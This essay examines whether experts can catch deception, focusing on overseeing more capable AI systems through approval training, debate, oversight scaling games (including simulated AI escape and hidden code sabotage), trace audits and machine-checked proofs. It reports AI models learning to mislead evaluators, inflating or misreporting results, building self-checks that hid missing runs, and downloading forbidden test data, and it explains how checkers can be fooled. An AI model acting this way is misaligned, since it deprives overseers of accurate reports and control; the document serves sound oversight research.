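An expert's best guess is better than a novice's, but an expert's statement such as "I'm 90% sure" deserves no more trust than the same statement from a novice. If the same holds for checking reports, experts would judge more of them correctly but wouldn't know which of their own judgements to doubt. The study did not test that directly.

People who consider themselves knowledgeable may claim to know things that don't exist. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning asked people how much they knew about personal finance and then how familiar they were with a list of financial terms, some of them invented, such as "pre-rated stocks". People who rated their general knowledge highly claimed more familiarity with the invented terms. In another experiment, this tendency persisted after people were warned that some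 items were fictitious.

That finding is a correlation, but the researchers also ran an experiment that gave some participants an easy geography quiz. Those participants felt more expert afterwards and claimed to know more places that did not exist. The result suggests one reason an invented reference might seem familiar to a specialist. However, the participants were mostly ordinary people with a high opinion of their own knowledge, and a professional with decades of training may be better at recognising what they don't know.

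The evidence that feeling expert makes people closed-minded is weaker. Ottati and colleagues (2015) proposed an "earned dogmatism effect", in which people who see themselves as experts feel entitled to hold fixed opinions. In several experiments, the researchers made some participants feel expert, for instance by giving them an easy political quiz, and those participants reported being less open to other views. Calin-Jageman (2018) repeated some of these experiments and found the effect with only some of the methods of making people feel expert. The original result may describe how people think experts are allowed to behave more than how experts treat evidence. It is a poor basis for assuming that a qualified checker will refuse to listen.

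### Technical staff and phishing

Phishing is closer to a direct test because it involves a real attempt at deception and people with relevant knowledge. An attacker sends a message that appears to come from a trusted source, usually to get a password or persuade the recipient to open a harmful link. Organisations and researchers can send harmless imitations and record who falls for them.

In *Social Phishing* (2007), Jagatic and colleagues sent students at Indiana University emails that linked to a fake login page. When the email seemed to come from a stranger at the university, 16% of the students entered their real passwords, compared with 72% when it seemed to come from a friend, whose name the researchers had found on social networks. Students of technology were less likely than others to be fooled, which suggests that technical knowledge, or an interest in the subject, gave them some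 protection.

In a larger study, the security company F-Secure (2022) found no such advantage among employees. It sent imitation phishing emails to more than 80,000 people in four organisations, two of which had enough technical staff for a comparison.

| | IT staff who clicked | Software operations staff who clicked | All employees who clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First organisation | 24% | 26% | 25% |
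| Second organisation | 21% | 30% | 11% |

Two organisations are too few to conclude that technical staff are generally easier to deceive. Their jobs may also bring them more automated messages with links, so a fake one looks more routine. Clicking a link is also a less serious mistake than typing in a password, which the Indiana study measured, since an engineer might click out of curiosity and go no further. Still, if technical knowledge protected people strongly, the effect should have been visible in at least one of the organisations.

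Even if technical knowledge makes each person harder to deceive, it may give the organisation little protection, because an attacker can write to everyone. Suppose ordinary employees fall for a message 20% of the time and engineers 10% of the time, each independently of the others. In a team of 20, the chance that at least one person falls for it is 99% for ordinary employees (1 − 0.8^20) and 88% for engineers (1 − 0.9^20).

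## What changes when the deceiver is more capable than the checker

Most of the deceivers so far were no better at the subject than the people they fooled. Harry Markopolos needed about four hours to work out that Madoff's returns could not be genuine, and the teenagers in Project Alpha knew far less physics than the physicists who tested them. An AI system might combine a swindler's skills with a better command of the subject than its checker. The argument for expert resistance assumes, as its fifth premise, that experts would still notice the deception.

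### Three advantages

A more capable deceiver may know more about the subject, which lets it hide a false claim among details that the checker cannot judge. It may also know more about how the checker judges, such as which pages an engineer reads closely and which tests they tend to run. And it can produce many versions of its work and submit only the most convincing.

A forger who can make many attempts may deceive even a checker who rejects most forgeries. Suppose a checker would reject 90% of a forger's drafts. If the drafts pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one of 16 would pass is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. The forger must then either use some knowledge of the checker to pick out a draft that would pass, or submit drafts one after another and hope that a rejection has no consequences.

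Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured the effect of selecting an AI adviser's most persuasive arguments. The adviser argued for one of two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that the judge, another AI model, had not read. The adviser wrote several versions of each argument, and a third model, which had not read the story either, picked the most persuasive. With more versions to choose from, the adviser won more often and the judge was right less often. Selection helped the adviser more when it was defending the wrong answer.

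### When checking is easier than producing

The main reply to the sceptics is that a checker doesn't have to match the deceiver, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes trial and error, but confirming that 83 × 97 is correct takes one multiplication. Khan and colleagues describe the idea that checking is easier as a fundamental assumption of proposals to have weaker overseers supervise stronger AI systems.

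We can most safely assume that experts will resist deception by a more capable system when its claim comes with a short certificate, meaning evidence that a checker can verify quickly and that could not exist if the claim were false. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime, because anyone can multiply them to check. A mathematical proof written so that a computer can check every line is also a certificate. The capability gap doesn't matter in these cases, because a more capable system can't change whether the evidence is valid.

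A test is weaker evidence, but often good enough. If a program is supposed to sort a list, the checker can give it a list and look at the result. This catches any fault that shows up on ordinary inputs. But a test covers only the inputs that someone tries. If a program fails on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. A deceiver can also choose a failing input that the usual tests are unlikely to include.

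Long, open-ended work may offer neither a certificate nor a decisive test. Suppose a safety report's conclusion depends on 1,000 steps, one of which is false. A reviewer with time to check 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Confirming that the report is sound would mean checking all 1,000, which could take as long as writing it. Checking the steps also would not reveal omissions, such as an alternative design that the report never mentions. Some questions, such as whether a plan is wise, have no agreed test.

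People also make mistakes when they carry out a check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore bases its guarantees on both how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. If each rate is 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 20% of the time and three independent checks at most 0.8% of the time. These figures are reassuring only if they hold for the claims a deceiver would choose. A system that knows the checker's weaknesses can concentrate on claims where both rates are much higher.

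### Training on human approval

Training that rewards human approval can unintentionally tailor a model's output to the people who check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* was an early test of this with real evaluators. Wen and colleagues trained one small language model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs. They compared how accurately people judged each model's output before and after the approval training.

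The evaluators were competent, but they were not leading experts and had little time. For the questions, the researchers hired 35 people through the freelance website Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult a text of several thousand words. For the programs, ten university students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves.

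The researchers used two reward models for the questions. The task-specific one imitated people's verdicts on this kind of answer, and the general one imitated the preferences of people comparing chatbots online.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong outputs approved, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
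| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. In the programming task, the share of wrong programs that the students caught fell from about 70% to 52%, although they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators of the question-answering model did worse than chance.

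The researchers designed the programming model's reward to resemble a human check. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Before this training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The code also became harder to read, which made evaluators depend more on their tests. The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence, including statistics, for wrong answers.

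These were small models working on problems that people without a time limit had already solved. Their advantage came from training, which had fitted them to the way people check things in a hurry. They did not need to know more than the evaluators about literature or programming.

Later work has weakened the question-answering result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training process had cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models received none of the text, so they could reward an answer only for sounding right. When the critics supplied the full texts and used a newer model, training with the general reward raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retest the task-specific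 reward.

The programming result has held up better. About 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the model's length limit, and a tight cap on program length may have encouraged dense code. But the critics write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. In a reply published in the same piece, the original researchers say that cutting texts short is common in practice. They had withheld the texts from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people without time to read long documents.

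The rise from 42.9% to 58.5% is therefore poor evidence about what ordinary approval training does. It is better evidence about training in which the source of the reward lacks the information to tell a true answer from a false one. An expert who rates reports without opening the underlying record is in much the same position, however well they know the subject.

### Setting two systems against each other

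If a checker cannot find the flaw in a long argument, another capable system might point it out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed doing this through debate. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less capable judge decides who has won. A lone adviser can leave out an awkward fact, but in a debate the opponent has an incentive to mention it. The judge only has to settle the points on which the two sides disagree, instead of searching the whole argument.

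In theory, if both sides of a debate play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) recounts. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and is thought to include many that such a judge could not check alone. But real debaters and judges are not perfect. Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and a lie buried in a long enough argument may be very hard to refute.

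Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested the idea with people in all the roles. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debating team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story, and a judge who hadn't read it answered a question about it using only their arguments and short quotations. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with one adviser. The adviser had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the mistakes judges made with a single adviser. The honest side had missed an argument or evidence it could have used in 46% of the mistakes they made with debate.

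When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over a single adviser. A few months later, Khan and colleagues used a stronger model and let it select the best of 16 versions of each argument. Their human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with one adviser and 60% unaided. AI judges reached more correct verdicts as debaters became more persuasive, but fewer as a lone adviser became more persuasive. Selecting among many attempts helps both sides of a debate, but in this experiment it helped the honest side more.

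Two follow-ups replaced the fiction with factual topics on which judges might already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments with 507 people, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

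| Human judges' accuracy | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues (60% unaided) | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, before → after | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, before → after | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate helped human judges more than a single adviser did in all four studies, but their accuracy after a debate varied widely. Carro and colleagues' judges were still wrong 42% of the time. Quotations are one likely reason for the variation. In the two fiction experiments, software confirmed that each marked quotation appeared in the story, so judges had some evidence that neither debater could fake. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no hidden text to quote from. The judges in that study also held false beliefs, which must have made their task harder, so the comparison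 does not isolate the effect of the quotations.

The debaters in the fiction experiments had information the judges lacked, but they were not more intelligent, and a judge who read the story would have caught up. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate does not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters and the judge have the same information.

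The single adviser is a harsh comparison, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, because ordinary AI systems are not wrong half the time. An experiment with only 1% deceptive advice would be more realistic. It would also be harder for the judges in one respect, because nobody would have told them to expect deception half the time.

Carro and colleagues found two ways to get more accurate verdicts from human judges. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, so confidence helped identify which verdicts needed another look. With several people's votes combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, and discussing the case as a group added no further improvement.

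### Persuading a judge without better evidence

In a debate, the opponent can challenge false claims, but a debater can still exploit the judge's biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI models argued over which suspect was guilty in short detective stories. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. The rewritten side might use more words, add professional-sounding jargon, rely on a logical fallacy or present its preferred information early. It could not invent facts, and the other side's speeches stayed the same.

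Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. The rewriting moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The study was too small to establish an effect for any one technique. Only 30% of the participants could say afterwards which side had used such a technique. Of those who could, 48% had voted for that side, compared with 63% of the rest.

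The researchers had screened the rewritten debates on six AI models, keeping a debate only if it moved at least one model in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. A deceiver could likewise test its arguments on models that react roughly as the expert would, without having to experiment on the expert.

Speaking order made an even larger difference. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Those who mentioned the physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This may only mean that careful readers mention evidence more often, but telling judges to start with the evidence would be easy to try.

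Liu and colleagues told the models which techniques to use, so their study doesn't show that a model would discover them on its own. But Carro and colleagues note that in some recent experiments where AI judges rewarded the winner, debaters did learn to exploit the judge. All the participants in Liu and colleagues' study were members of the public, so it doesn't show whether an experienced detective would ignore the jargon.

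### Oversight as a contest between ratings

Most of these experiments compare one kind of deceiver with one kind of judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap grows. They had AI models of different strengths play games in which one tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. They then gave each model an Elo rating for each role, as chess federations do for players. The ratings predict the result:

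chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)),

where the gap is the deceiver's rating minus the overseer's. If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. With a gap of 400 points, the overseer's chance is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. At 800 points it is 1 / (1 + 100), or about 1%.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. Engels and colleagues measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. General capability improves skill more in some games than in others. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, so more intelligence gives neither an advantage. If an extra 400 points of general capability give a deceiver a lead of only 100 points in some game, the overseer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^0.25), or 36%.

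Engels and colleagues studied four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In the debate game, a judge tries to pick the correct side. In the code game, one model hides a malfunction in a program and another inspects it. In the war game, a simulated AI system tries to escape the company that built it while a monitor tries to stop it.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a general gap of 400 | Effect of greater general capability |
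|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Villagers improved faster than killers |
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improved, debaters did not |
| Hidden malfunctions in code | 10.0% | Attackers improved faster than inspectors |
| War game | 9.4% | Monitors improved, escaping systems hardly did |

The debate figure is the least impressive, even though it looks best. A judge who guesses will be right 50% of the time, while guessing almost never succeeds in the other games.

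All four figures are projections from trend lines. They also assume that developers bridge the gap in the best number of steps, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so five steps that each work 90% of the time would all work only 59% of the time.

The code game offers some evidence that skill at a task is different from skill at hiding things. More capable attackers scored higher because more of their sabotaged programs worked as intended. Among the programs that worked, those by stronger models were no more likely to get past the inspector. Even the strongest attackers did not clearly win more than half their games against the weakest inspectors, so the 10.0% figure depends heavily on the trend continuing.

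The overseers were all AI models, and the deceivers were following instructions to deceive. Engels and colleagues say many of the hidden malfunctions would have been obvious to a human programmer. Nobody has worked out where a leading human engineer would fall on these scales, or how fast an engineer's chances decline as the systems improve. The study's finding that this decline depends on the task is more likely to hold up, and it means organisations can choose forms of checking in which extra capability helps the overseer more than the deceiver.

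### Questioning two AI suspects

People can also question an AI system directly, much as the federal agents questioned students about cheating. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) turned this into a game for visitors to an Italian science festival. Each player read about a fictional incident, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account, then questioned two AI agents, one instructed to tell the truth and the other allowed to lie. The player could ask each agent up to four questions before deciding which to shut down.

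In 415 completed sessions, players correctly identified the deceptive agent 235 times, or 56.6%. Guessing would have given 50%, and observers judging whether strangers are lying average 54%. Players who used all eight questions did no better than average. Players who accused an agent outright were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for players who didn't.

The deceptive agent in this game left recognisable traces, but the players failed to use them. On average it gave shorter answers, used expressions such as "perhaps" about twice as often and asked the player three times as many questions. A simple statistical formula based on these habits picked the right agent 75.6% of the time, and choosing the agent that used fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time.

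The researchers fitted the formula to sessions in which they already knew who was lying, an advantage real checkers rarely have. It would also be much less useful once a deceiver learned about it, since a model can easily write longer answers and stop hedging. The AI agents didn't have to be especially capable, since both were GPT-4.1, a model well behind the strongest of 2026. The players were untrained, had only a few minutes of questioning and could not check any answer against a log or a witness. The federal agents did far better partly because they could obtain confessions, whereas this AI suspect had instructions never to reveal its role.

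### The experiment nobody has run

No experiment has tested leading experts, with ample time, against a deceiver far more capable than they are. More time and expertise should help the checker, and a wider capability gap should help the deceiver, but nobody has measured which would matter more. The evaluators who judged answers about long texts used their full three minutes, which suggests that some would have done better with an hour. But even an extra week would help much less if a report contained nothing that could expose its flaw.

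Such an experiment would be hard to design. The researchers would have to know which claims were false even if the best experts could not tell. They would also need a system far more capable than those experts that would try to deceive them, and conditions safe enough to allow this.

Chess could provide a first test of whether experts can resist deception by a more capable system. The best programs play far better than any grandmaster, and another program can establish which moves are mistakes. Researchers could give grandmasters several hours to decide whether a program's advice was sound, and have the program occasionally recommend a losing move with a persuasive explanation. But a bad chess move often has a concrete refutation that a strong player can follow once they see it, while a flawed design for a power station or a misleading summary of a year's research may not have one.

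## Checking claims against records the deceiver does not control

A flawed report may show no sign of its flaw and still contradict outside evidence. A deceiver who knows the subject can pass a plausibility check just by revising the story until nothing looks odd. Independent verification is harder to defeat, because revising the report doesn't change a hospital's files or the clearing-house records that contradicted Madoff's statements.

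Suppose ten outside parties each hold a record that bears on a report. If the report is false, the deceiver has a 50% chance of arranging or guessing a match with each record, independently of the others. All ten records will match a false report about 0.1% of the time (0.5^10). Suppose also that, because of clerical errors, each record has a 2% chance of disagreeing with an honest report. Only 82% of honest reports will then match all ten. A checker who allows one mismatch will pass 98% of honest reports and about 1% of false ones.

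Checking a claim against ten records works only if the records are separate. If all ten come from one office where the deceiver has an accomplice, ten matches are no better evidence than one, and a false report could pass half the time.

### The spreadsheets behind clinical trials

Clinical trials give an idea of how much it can help to check the underlying record. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) describes screening all 526 randomised trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020, when he was one of its editors. For 153 trials he had the individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each participant and a column for each measurement. For the rest he had only the manuscript and supporting documents.

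He counted data as false if he found, for example, copied blocks of numbers, impossible values or wrong calculations. He called a trial a "zombie" if the false data were bad enough that he thought a journal would have retracted it.

| | Trials | False data found | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With individual patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without individual patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

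A typical paper uses ten averages to summarise about five characteristics of the patients at the start of a trial, such as age and weight. The median spreadsheet, by contrast, had 4,559 cells. Carlisle coloured the cells by value, searched for repeated sequences and looked separately at the digits after the decimal point. He could see patterns that real patients would not produce, although he could rarely tell whether a single value was true.

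Summaries occasionally contain such patterns too. One trial without a spreadsheet reported 32 patient counts, all even. If odd and even counts were equally likely and independent, that would happen about once in four billion trials. But a statistical test for treatment groups that were suspiciously alike or different at the start found nothing unusual in 61 of the 73 trials with false data.

Until early 2019, the journal asked for data only when something about a trial looked suspicious, and it received spreadsheets for 16 of 314 trials. It then began asking routinely for data on trials from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts, and it received spreadsheets for 137 of the next 212 trials. Because the journal did not choose these trials at random, the 44% does not apply to clinical trials in general, and part of the gap between 44% and 2% may reflect which trials it picked.

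But selection on suspicion cannot explain most of it. After the change, Carlisle still found false data in 59 of the 137 spreadsheets, or 43%. Among trials from mainland China, he found false data in 4 of 47 before the change and 23 of 49 after it. The true rate of false data there is unlikely to have risen fivefold in the spring of 2019. He may have been looking harder by then, and he asks whether finding false data from some countries had made him more likely to see it in other trials from those countries.

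A more serious problem, and the most important in his view, is that the verdicts are one person's opinion. He knew who the authors were, and trusted a trial less if they had submitted a zombie before. No second assessor judged the same spreadsheets blind, so the study cannot provide a false-alarm rate. Some of the false data were honest mistakes, and the journal published two of the trials after their authors corrected what seemed to be minor errors.

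The study also describes problems that Carlisle missed at first. He had edited one trial through five revisions, and the journal published it in March 2019, the month it first asked for the data. The spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns. He found copied segments only when he sorted the rows by age, height and weight, and the analysis took him more than 24 hours. In another trial, he did not notice repeated sequences in the spreadsheet until the paper's fourth revision. The authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

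Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 trials that the same journal had received between March 2019 and March 2020. They classed 62 as concerning, 51 of them because of false data. The worst trials all came from single hospitals or centres and tended to have slightly fewer authors, but no other feature reliably distinguished them. The team concluded that detecting such trials often depends on individual patient data. This supports the earlier result but does not replicate it, because the trials overlap and the team relied partly on integrity investigations from the time of submission. A cleaner test would give assessors the spreadsheets for only a random half of the trials.

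A spreadsheet from the authors is not independent evidence, since they could have invented it. It helped because thousands of values are harder to invent convincingly than ten averages, and these fabricators took shortcuts such as copying and pasting. A competent programmer could simulate several hundred patients with realistic heights, weights and blood pressures and no repeated blocks. To catch that, a checker would need the hospital's own records or a way to contact the patients.

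### Auditing an AI system's research

An AI system that does research on a computer can leave a much fuller record than most laboratories keep. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe a system that plans and runs studies and automatically saves its queries, code and results. They tested whether this record, which they call a trace, would help an AI auditor catch a misleading report.

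They took 50 claims from the system's report on a method for classifying stars and altered 25 of them, for instance by inflating an effect or deleting a caveat. They did this five times with different selections of claims. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had to label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers scored it by F1, which combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

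The auditor's F1 score was 0.965 with the trace and 0.268 with the report alone. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, and recall, the detection rate. It is 1 if the auditor flags every altered claim and nothing else, and low if either precision or recall is low.

The auditor's score of 0.268 is lower than the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging all 50 claims without reading them. This may reflect caution, since only the label "misrepresented" counted as a flag, and an auditor with nothing to compare a claim against has good reason not to use that label. If all its flags were right, a score of 0.268 would mean that it caught only about 15% of the altered claims.

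The high score may not hold where false claims are rare, because half the claims in the test were false. If precision and recall were both 96.5%, the false-alarm rate was about 3.5%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, only about 22% of the auditor's flags would be right if 1% of claims were false. The researchers also altered the report but not the trace, so the experiment measures how well an auditor can compare a false report with a true record.

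Auditors sometimes missed a deception even when the evidence was in the record. Queen and colleagues ran the same test on two other AI systems, which organised their files less well. In one case, the altered report raised a figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary file only pointed to another file that held the true value. In another, a warning about the evaluation was removed from the report, and all three auditors missed the change. The evidence for the warning was scattered across several experiments.

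The researchers then tested the idea with people. They planted 36 errors in a paper about one of the system's projects and randomly divided eight reviewers into two groups. Each reviewer had the paper, the code and one hour. One group also had the trace and an AI auditor that could answer questions about it.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, trace and AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
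| Problems reported per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

An average of 0.25 means one reviewer found one error and the other three found none. With four people in each group, one unusually good or bad reviewer could change the result a great deal, so the fourteenfold difference is a very rough estimate.

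The experiment also combined two aids, the trace and AI tools. The group with only the paper and code was not allowed to use AI, so the advantage could have come from the trace, the AI or the combination. Two more groups would separate these effects, one with the trace but no AI and one with AI but no trace. The automated test used the same auditor in both conditions, which gives some reason to think that the trace matters.

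Even the better-equipped reviewers found only about a tenth of the planted errors, whereas peer reviewers of medical manuscripts found a quarter to a third. But the tasks differed, since Queen and colleagues had removed the easy errors beforehand, and many of the rest contradicted only the code or the logs. The reviewers' other findings may also have been real problems that nobody planted.

An AI auditor also helped uncover a violation that nobody had planted. During one project, the research system had downloaded test data it had instructions to avoid. The auditor traced this to a particular round of work. The researchers then restored an earlier copy of the project, blocked the source and reran the later rounds.

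### Papers that do not match their own files

Planted errors don't show how often untampered AI-written research fails to match its own records. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly from American national laboratories, to propose 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers along with code and logs. The agents' instructions stated the standards in advance, including a rule that reported numbers must trace to a log.

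An AI judge compared each paper with its files. 21 papers passed the integrity check, one was complete, and none met all the conditions the scientists had set. Among the 114 that failed on integrity, the most common problems were a mismatch between paper and code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the evidence (85) and claims of work the agent had not done (68).

A paper failed if it missed even one criterion. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, met 97.8% of the individual integrity criteria but passed on only 11 of its 15 papers. Lee and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra as the judge, and compared its verdicts with criticisms from scientists who had read some of the papers without knowing which agent wrote them. When the grading criteria covered a major weakness that a scientist had raised, the judge agreed 83% of the time. This shows that the judge detects many real flaws, but not how often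 it reports flaws in sound papers.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of the papers with a different judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed 6. The number of papers that pass therefore depends heavily on the judge. However, both judges ranked OpenAI's agents above the others, so favouritism by the original judge, an OpenAI model, is unlikely to fully explain their lead.

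Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked a sample of numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of the 211 that reported results, they traced 158 to the right source and could not find support for 53. Of those 53, 47 were somewhere in the agents' files but belonged to something else, so the agents had apparently not made them up. In one paper, the old method's score appeared as the new method's, and in another, the result of a single run appeared as an average over several. The other six were missing from the files, though an agent may have calculated some of them without saving them.

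Automatically searching the files for each number in the paper would have accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers in this sample, because the files contain so many values that almost any number appears in them. A useful check has to establish which run produced the number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the files, then tests whether slightly different numbers would fit equally well. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were right.

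The program left most numbers uncertified, and most of those were also correct. A checker who treated every uncertified number as false would therefore make more false accusations than correct ones.

A misplaced number may be a careless mistake or a deception. Careless bookkeeping should sometimes make the agent's method look better and sometimes worse. Errors that consistently make it look better would fit the definition of deception used here, whatever the agent "intended". Either way, the number would look reasonable to a reader who had only the paper.

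An agent's checks on its own work may repeat the mistakes in that work. Lee and colleagues describe how Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments, then left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It built a completion check from that program's list instead of the original plan, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete. The agent kept relying on the check in later reviews.

*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) tested a more independent check. Whenever an AI writer adds or changes a number, it must supply a few lines of code that calculate it from the raw data. A separate program runs the code and compares the result with the number in the text. The code has to use data files that existed before the writing began and have not changed since, so the writer can't create a file and then cite it.

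Researchers planted errors in papers and had AI writers revise them. When a check on the papers' claims was optional, the main writing model left as many errors as it did without the check. When the check ran automatically after each edit, the writers corrected every planted error, even a writer instructed to keep its results favourable. By contrast, AI reviewers who read papers with five wrong numbers quoted at least one of those numbers in more than nine out of ten reviews, but lowered their scores by at most about 3 points out of 100.

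The automatic check still can't verify that the code calculates what the sentence describes. In one example from Nguyen and Bagci, the code could correctly count 14 data series when the sentence referred to 12 distinct ones.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a checker can be certain of a result without being able to find it. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps, regardless of why anyone chose it. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), mathematicians can confidently build on a result checked this way wherever it was published, so they no longer have to rely on a journal's reputation.

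On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had produced with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The first version of the proof ran to 17 million lines (*Pruned or Rewritten?*, 2026). At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, one person would need about 16 years to read it.

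*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes how outside mathematicians and programmers rebuilt the proof and ran every part of it through Lean's kernel. Andrew Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files, listed the axioms behind the final theorems and ran a second, independently written kernel. The day after the release, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. By then, several other checking programs had accepted it, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking* (2026) repeats the verification on a different type of processor.

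The kernel certified the proof without anyone first rewriting the whole argument in a form people could follow. The kernel is far less capable than the system that found the proof, but that difference gives the system no advantage.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they mean. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a particular line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If someone wrote a definition that treated every zero off the line as an exception, the resulting "theorem" would be trivial, and the kernel would accept it. The verifiers guarded against this by using two independent tools to confirm that the proved statement was the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib. That definition is a few lines long, so a mathematician can read it much more easily than the 17 million lines of proof.

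J. L. Nielsen objected that parts of the proof were vacuously true, like the statement that every unicorn in the room is purple. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examines the objection with a separate build of the proof. A vacuous statement in the middle of a proof may be useless, but logically it cannot make a false conclusion follow. It would be dangerous in the final statement, where it could change what the theorem means. An extra axiom would also be dangerous, because the kernel accepts axioms without proof. This is why the verifiers compared the final statement and listed the axioms.

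Ordinary assumptions need checking too. *More than 83.69% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) contains Lean proofs that leave no marked gaps and use only standard axioms, but they take several steps of the paper's argument as hypotheses instead of proving them. Lean therefore confirms only that the conclusion follows if those steps are right, and a person must check the steps. The paper lists them, but a deceiver could report only that Lean accepted the proofs.

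An engineer could use the same approach to prove that a program always sorts a list correctly. It is much harder to state formally that a medical device is safe or a research plan is sensible, and a proof doesn't cover anything the formal statement leaves out.

### Forged, selected and unreadable records

A record is independent only while the deceiver cannot write to it. Wirecard's auditors accepted images of bank balances from the people they were auditing, and an AI system that can edit its own logs could similarly supply false evidence. Developers can reduce this risk by having a separate program write the logs and store them where the system has no access. This is more secure than asking the system to report what it did, but a system skilled at breaking into computers may get around it.

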